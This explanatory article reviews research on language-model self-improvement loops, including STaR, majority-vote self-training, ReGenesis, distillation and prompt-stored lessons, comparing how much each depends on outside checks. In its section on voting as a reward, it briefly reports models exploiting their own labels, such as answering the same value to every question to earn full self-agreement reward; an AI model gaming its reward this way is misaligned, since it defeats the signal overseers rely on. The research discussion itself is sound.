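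An independent check can keep an agent from acting on incorrect feedback. In one case from *CP-Agent* (2026), a correct solution to a programming problem passed the public test but failed several model-generated tests. The agent treated the failures as a possible bug, looked for a real counterexample by other means, found none and kept its solution.

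## Can a scaffold's gains be made lasting without an outside check?

Loops like CP-Agent's improve one answer and leave the model as it was. To make the improvement last, researchers put the loop inside a larger cycle:

1. A scaffold or repeated sampling produces answers that are better on average than the bare model's.
2. A selection rule keeps some of the answers.
3. The model trains on the answers kept, or a program stores lessons from them in a prompt or memory.
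4. The cycle starts again with the improved system.

*Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025) describes the aim as moving the gains of methods such as self-consistency and Self-Refine into the weights through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Gai and colleagues found that a model of the same size may not absorb all of a scaffold's gain. What it absorbs depends on how the examples are chosen, because those are what it learns from.

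### Training on answers that match the key

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) ran the cycle with GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model. The model wrote a chain of reasoning for each training question. The program kept the chains that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the model on them, and had the new model answer the questions again. Each round of training started from the original model to avoid overfitting.

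This cycle stalls once the model solves no new questions, because its failures add nothing to the training data. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each question it had missed and asked it for reasoning that led to that answer. They left the hint out of the training example, as if the model had worked out the answer unaided. They thus used the answer key to produce answers as well as select them. On CommonsenseQA, the trained model scored 72.5%, 35.9 points more than the original model had with worked examples in the prompt and about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

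A correct final answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. Suppose a model can solve half of a set of five-option multiple-choice questions and guesses at random on the rest. It gets about 60% right, and about one in six of the reasoning chains that pass a filter for correct answers got there by luck.

### Training on the most popular answer

Later that year, in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the answer key with a majority vote. PaLM 540B wrote 32 solutions to each training question, and the program kept every solution that ended in the most common answer. In one example, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 dishes and tips 20%. Two solutions reach $108, while a third leaves out the appetizer and reaches $96, so the program keeps the two that agree.

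After this training, the model's voting accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Across the six tests, a single chain from the trained model did about as well as a vote by the original model or better. Training had therefore built the vote's gain into the weights without an answer key, though people supplied the questions and the worked examples in the prompt.

Some wrong solutions got into the training data, but their share was smaller than the vote's error rate because fewer solutions tended to agree on the winning answer when it was wrong. Suppose the vote is right on 75 of 100 questions, where an average of 28 of the 32 solutions agree with it, and wrong on the other 25, where an average of ten agree. The program then keeps 2,100 right solutions and 250 wrong ones, so about 11% of the data is wrong.

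### How a vote can entrench errors

A vote can also make a model worse on the questions it usually gets wrong. Suppose each question has two possible answers, five independent answers decide the vote, and training makes the model's chance of answering correctly equal to the vote's. If that chance is p before a round of training, afterwards it is

p′ = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The table follows two kinds of question over three rounds, with the chance of a right answer in percent.

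| Rounds of training | Usually right at first | Usually wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 68 | 32 |
| 2 | 81 | 19 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 |

If 70% of the questions are ones the model usually gets right, three rounds of training raise its overall accuracy from 54% to 68%, and further rounds bring it closer to 70%. But the model now gets the other questions wrong almost every time. The chance that five tries at one of those questions include a right answer, which a checker could pick out, falls from 92% before training to 22% after three rounds.

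In real training, learning from one question changes the answers to others. PaLM, for instance, also improved on tests outside its training data.

### One scaffold with two filters

*ReGenesis* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2024) compares the two selection rules most directly. Its scaffold starts with 25 general guidelines, such as breaking a problem into smaller parts. The model, Mistral-7B, adapts each guideline to the question, turns it into an outline, and writes a solution that follows the outline. The program then filters the 25 solutions and trains the model on up to five of them.

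The table compares this scaffold with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting under both filters. The scores, in percent, are for votes by the trained models.

| How the model wrote its training solutions | Filter | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Majority vote | 62.3 | 79.0 |
| Chain of thought | True answers | 66.3 | 81.7 |
| ReGenesis scaffold | Majority vote | 62.8 | 83.1 |
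| ReGenesis scaffold | True answers | 76.6 | 91.3 |

On GSM8K, the scaffold added 10.3 points over chain of thought when the program filtered solutions by the true answers, but only half a point when it filtered them by the vote. On StrategyQA, the gains were 9.6 points with the true answers and 4.1 with the vote. The structure evidently helped the model write useful solutions, but the program needed the true answers to identify most of them.

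In the true-answer version, Peng and colleagues also used the answer key to give hints on questions for which the scaffold had produced no correct solution. These hints probably explain little of the difference on GSM8K, where the scaffold had already produced a correct solution to 98.4% of the training questions.

Part of the training gain may have come from making up for a weak prompt. The untrained model's voting score on GSM8K was 60.0% in one of the paper's tables and 56.3% in another. When each model gave a single answer, the untrained model scored 68.3% with three worked examples in its prompt, while the scaffold-trained model scored 63.6% with none. The scaffold's gains did carry over to six tests outside the training data, where models trained with it and the key improved by 6.1% on average, while earlier methods, including STaR, lowered scores by about 4.6%.

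### Voting as a reward

More recent methods use the vote as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out that, as is usual with voting, these methods work only when a program can tell whether answers match.

Training without an answer key can work almost as well as training with one. In *Better, Faster* (2026), several Qwen2.5 models trained on majority answers gained 6.14% on average, slightly less than with true answers. The difference may have been small because the majority was usually right on those training questions.

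The danger grows as training is repeated. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), training on majority votes can improve a model at first, but performance can then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own labels. For example, a model that answers 1 to every question agrees with itself perfectly and earns the full reward. Newer methods discard labels with weak support or check whether correct answers are disappearing from the vote. These safeguards should slow the damage, but a mistake the model makes confidently and consistently can still pass.

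### Where recent methods get their signal

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* turns a loop similar to Reflexion's into a training method. When a retry succeeds, the method rewards only the words of the reflection that preceded it. The outside signal comes from a checker, which determines both when the model reflects and when it is rewarded. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle like the Game of 24, the checker just evaluates the expression. On function calls, it compares the model's call with a labelled answer.

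The lasting gain is in first attempts, which need no checker after training. Qwen2.5-7B's first-try accuracy on Countdown rose from 31.7% to 41.6%, and Qwen2-7B's on function calls rose from 66.4% to 72.2%, even though the training never rewarded first answers. The researchers suggest that practice in reflecting improves reasoning in general. Their main results don't include a model rewarded directly for correct first answers, so the results can't show that training reflections is a better use of the checker.

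In Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, the outside signal is a set of verified solutions to 14,717 mathematics problems. A student model writes a solution. A copy of the same model, the teacher, reads that solution with the verified one also in its context. For each of the m tokens, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token, p_t, towards the teacher's, q_t, by reducing

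(1/m) Σ D(q_t ‖ p_t),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

Earlier versions froze the teacher. Yin and colleagues found that a frozen teacher was little help in recovering from mistakes. At the end of a wrong solution, it gave stopping an average probability of 94.5%. They therefore updated the teacher along with the student, and over 200 steps the teacher's probability of stopping after a wrong solution fell from 90.4% to 41.3%. The method also trains the student on shorter rewrites of its own solutions, again using the answer key to choose which rewrites to keep.

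In non-thinking mode, Qwen3-8B's average score on four sets of competition problems rose from 19.5% to 66.0%, compared with 41.0% when the teacher stayed frozen. But the untrained model already scored 62.1% in thinking mode, with answers of about the same length, so most of the gain seems to come from getting the non-thinking mode to reason as the thinking mode already did. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, finished ten points below its untrained thinking mode. Gemma-4-12B provides better evidence of a real improvement, since its score rose from 56.2% to 63.6% while its answers stayed the same length.

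*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a scaffold during training and removes it for the test. Every ten steps, GPT-5.5 reads a smaller student model's attempts and writes advice for each type of task, such as how to find and place a second object. This advice appears in at most about half of the student's training prompts, so the student also trains without it.

The advice helps because of how the training works. The student attempts each task several times and learns only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a mixed group is

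1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

At a 2% success rate, about 15% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. Advice that raises the success rate to 30% increases that share to 94%. The same checker judges the attempts either way, but the model can learn much more from its verdicts when it has the advice.

In AlfWorld, a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 93.9% without the scaffold, compared with 86.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. (The two averages weight task types differently; with equal weights, the ordinary result would be about 84.6%.) The student scored 78.6% with a fixed set of published skill notes in place of the changing advice, and 79.8% when GPT-5.5's advice was not tested on held-out tasks. Poor advice can therefore do lasting harm even when the game scores every attempt correctly. *AutoScaffold* relies on that scoring, a stronger model and the held-out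 tests, and for mathematics it also uses reference solutions.

### Useless hints and a real checker

A retry may not need a good hint to produce useful training data. *PI Distillation* (2026), a dashboard, summarises three days of experiments from May 2026. ("PI" stands for privileged information, such as the right answer.) In the main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B attempted mathematics problems, retried the ones it got wrong, and trained on its correct solutions.

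| Added to the retry prompt | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 12.0 |
| A nonsense word | 10.8 |
| A wrong answer | 9.8 |
| Only a notice of failure and "try again" | 8.8 |
| No retry; 16 first attempts per problem instead | 1.4 |

According to the dashboard, the content of the hint is irrelevant. However, all four retry conditions used the true answers to choose which problems to retry and which solutions to keep. The experiment therefore tests whether the true answers are also useful as hints, not whether training can work without them.

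Even the narrower conclusion is uncertain. *STaR "Try Again" (3-seed)*, a page from the same site, reports gains of 10.1, 7.3 and 9.1 points from three runs of the bare retry. The dashboard labels their standard deviation, 1.4, as a 95% confidence interval, but the actual interval is about ±3.5. If the 0.7 reported for the correct-answer condition is also a standard deviation, that condition's 3.2-point advantage over the bare retry has a p-value of about 0.04. The correct answer probably does help somewhat.

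The dashboard also attributes the advantage over 16 first attempts to the model knowing it had failed. This conflicts with the Lean and Python experiments, in which failure notices did little or nothing. The counts are also odd. The model failed about 6,500 problems at first, then solved 49% of them on the retry. If it attempted all 10,000 problems in the dataset, it solved only 35% on the first try, even though the problems left for the retry should have been harder. A possible explanation is that the retry fixed a fault in the first prompt.

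Filtered retries lowered the score by 2.4 points in Lean, and according to the dashboard, a third round of training reverses some of the progress. The dashboard labels the bare-retry result critical to a paper but doesn't identify the paper, so the findings are best treated as preliminary. The supply of good retries depends on the task. In *R³L* (2026), which trains on retries scored by the environment, a 7-billion-parameter model's retries beat its first attempts 73.9% of the time in AlfWorld but only 36.5% in WebShop.

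### Lessons stored in prompts and memory

Storing lessons as text avoids training, but it still requires a way to tell which lessons are good. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) trains a model to rewrite an agent's standing instructions after each batch of tasks. The model's reward is the agent's average score when the agent repeats the batch with the new instructions, so the outside signal is again the task's own score.

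In a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) studied agents that meet each task only once. The agents used Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which collects lessons in a "playbook" inside the prompt. Hu also tested two versions of ACE in which the component that writes the playbook has its own memory. Neither reliably beat ordinary ACE on AppWorld, a test whose tasks are related and share interfaces. With a smaller model, one version produced a much larger playbook and did worse. On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied test of tool use, ACE gave no consistent improvement over agents that stored no lessons.

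Hu then audited 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed. The benchmark was flawed in all 74, and in 35 the agent had also made mistakes. Hu chose these tasks because agents failed them, so they don't show how common such flaws are. But an agent that draws a lesson from a failure the benchmark caused may learn to avoid something it did right.

In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) had six models write "skills", documents that explain how to do a type of task. Each model wrote its skills from one example of the task, and the same agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used them on several versions of the task. These are the average success rates over 20 tasks.

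| Skills available to the agent | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2 |
| Written by a model in one pass | 30.4 |
| Revised once by the model after trying them out | 31.1 |
| Revised with a teacher that had the human-written skills | 27.5 |
| Written by people | 74.5 |

Models can evidently write lasting and useful instructions without being told whether their work passed or failed. The model did have some outside information when it revised its skills, because it could see what happened when it used them, but revision added little to the first version.

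Zhong and colleagues conclude that outside feedback drives improvement while self-feedback leads to drift. They base this on a longer test of four rounds, with one model and one category of office tasks. Accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply under self-feedback, but kept rising with the teacher's feedback. The averages in the table don't show this advantage, partly because they combine opposite results. The teacher's feedback beat self-feedback by 4.5 points for the three Claude models but trailed it by nearly 12 for the three Gemini models. The agent also used only 41% of the skills that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote with the teacher's help, which limited how much that feedback could improve its work.

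### How far closed loops have got

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and classifies them by what each system improves and who validates the improvement. In nearly all of them, the systems use an automatic signal to evaluate changes, and people audit the results. Few systems generate, validate and apply their own changes without human review.

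A loop can have an outside check without a human reviewer. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, a model invents its own problems and learns to solve them. Chen, Wang and Qu report that this kind of self-play works very well when a program can verify the answers.

The survey ranks signals by reliability, with proof checkers at the top, followed by test results, then trained or prompted judges, and finally a model's own confidence or agreement with itself. Systems with more reliable signals tend to show stronger self-improvement, though the survey describes this pattern only qualitatively. Consistent with this pattern, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that 69% of 45 self-improving systems relied on machine-checkable targets, such as a test suite or an exact answer. Researchers may also favour such targets because they make success easier to demonstrate.

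Reliable signals don't guarantee stable training. In one study the survey describes, a model's coding accuracy climbed and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though its reward came from a real pass-or-fail check.

Some models have improved without an outside check. In Self-Verified Distillation, a model answers unlabelled questions, checks its own solutions and is trained on those that pass. This improved its performance in mathematics, science and coding. Another method improved code generation by training a model on its own samples without any verifier. Chen, Wang and Qu note that no one yet knows at what point such gains stop. They interpret the evidence as showing that models trained repeatedly on only their own output eventually degrade, but say no one has established the minimum outside information needed to prevent this.
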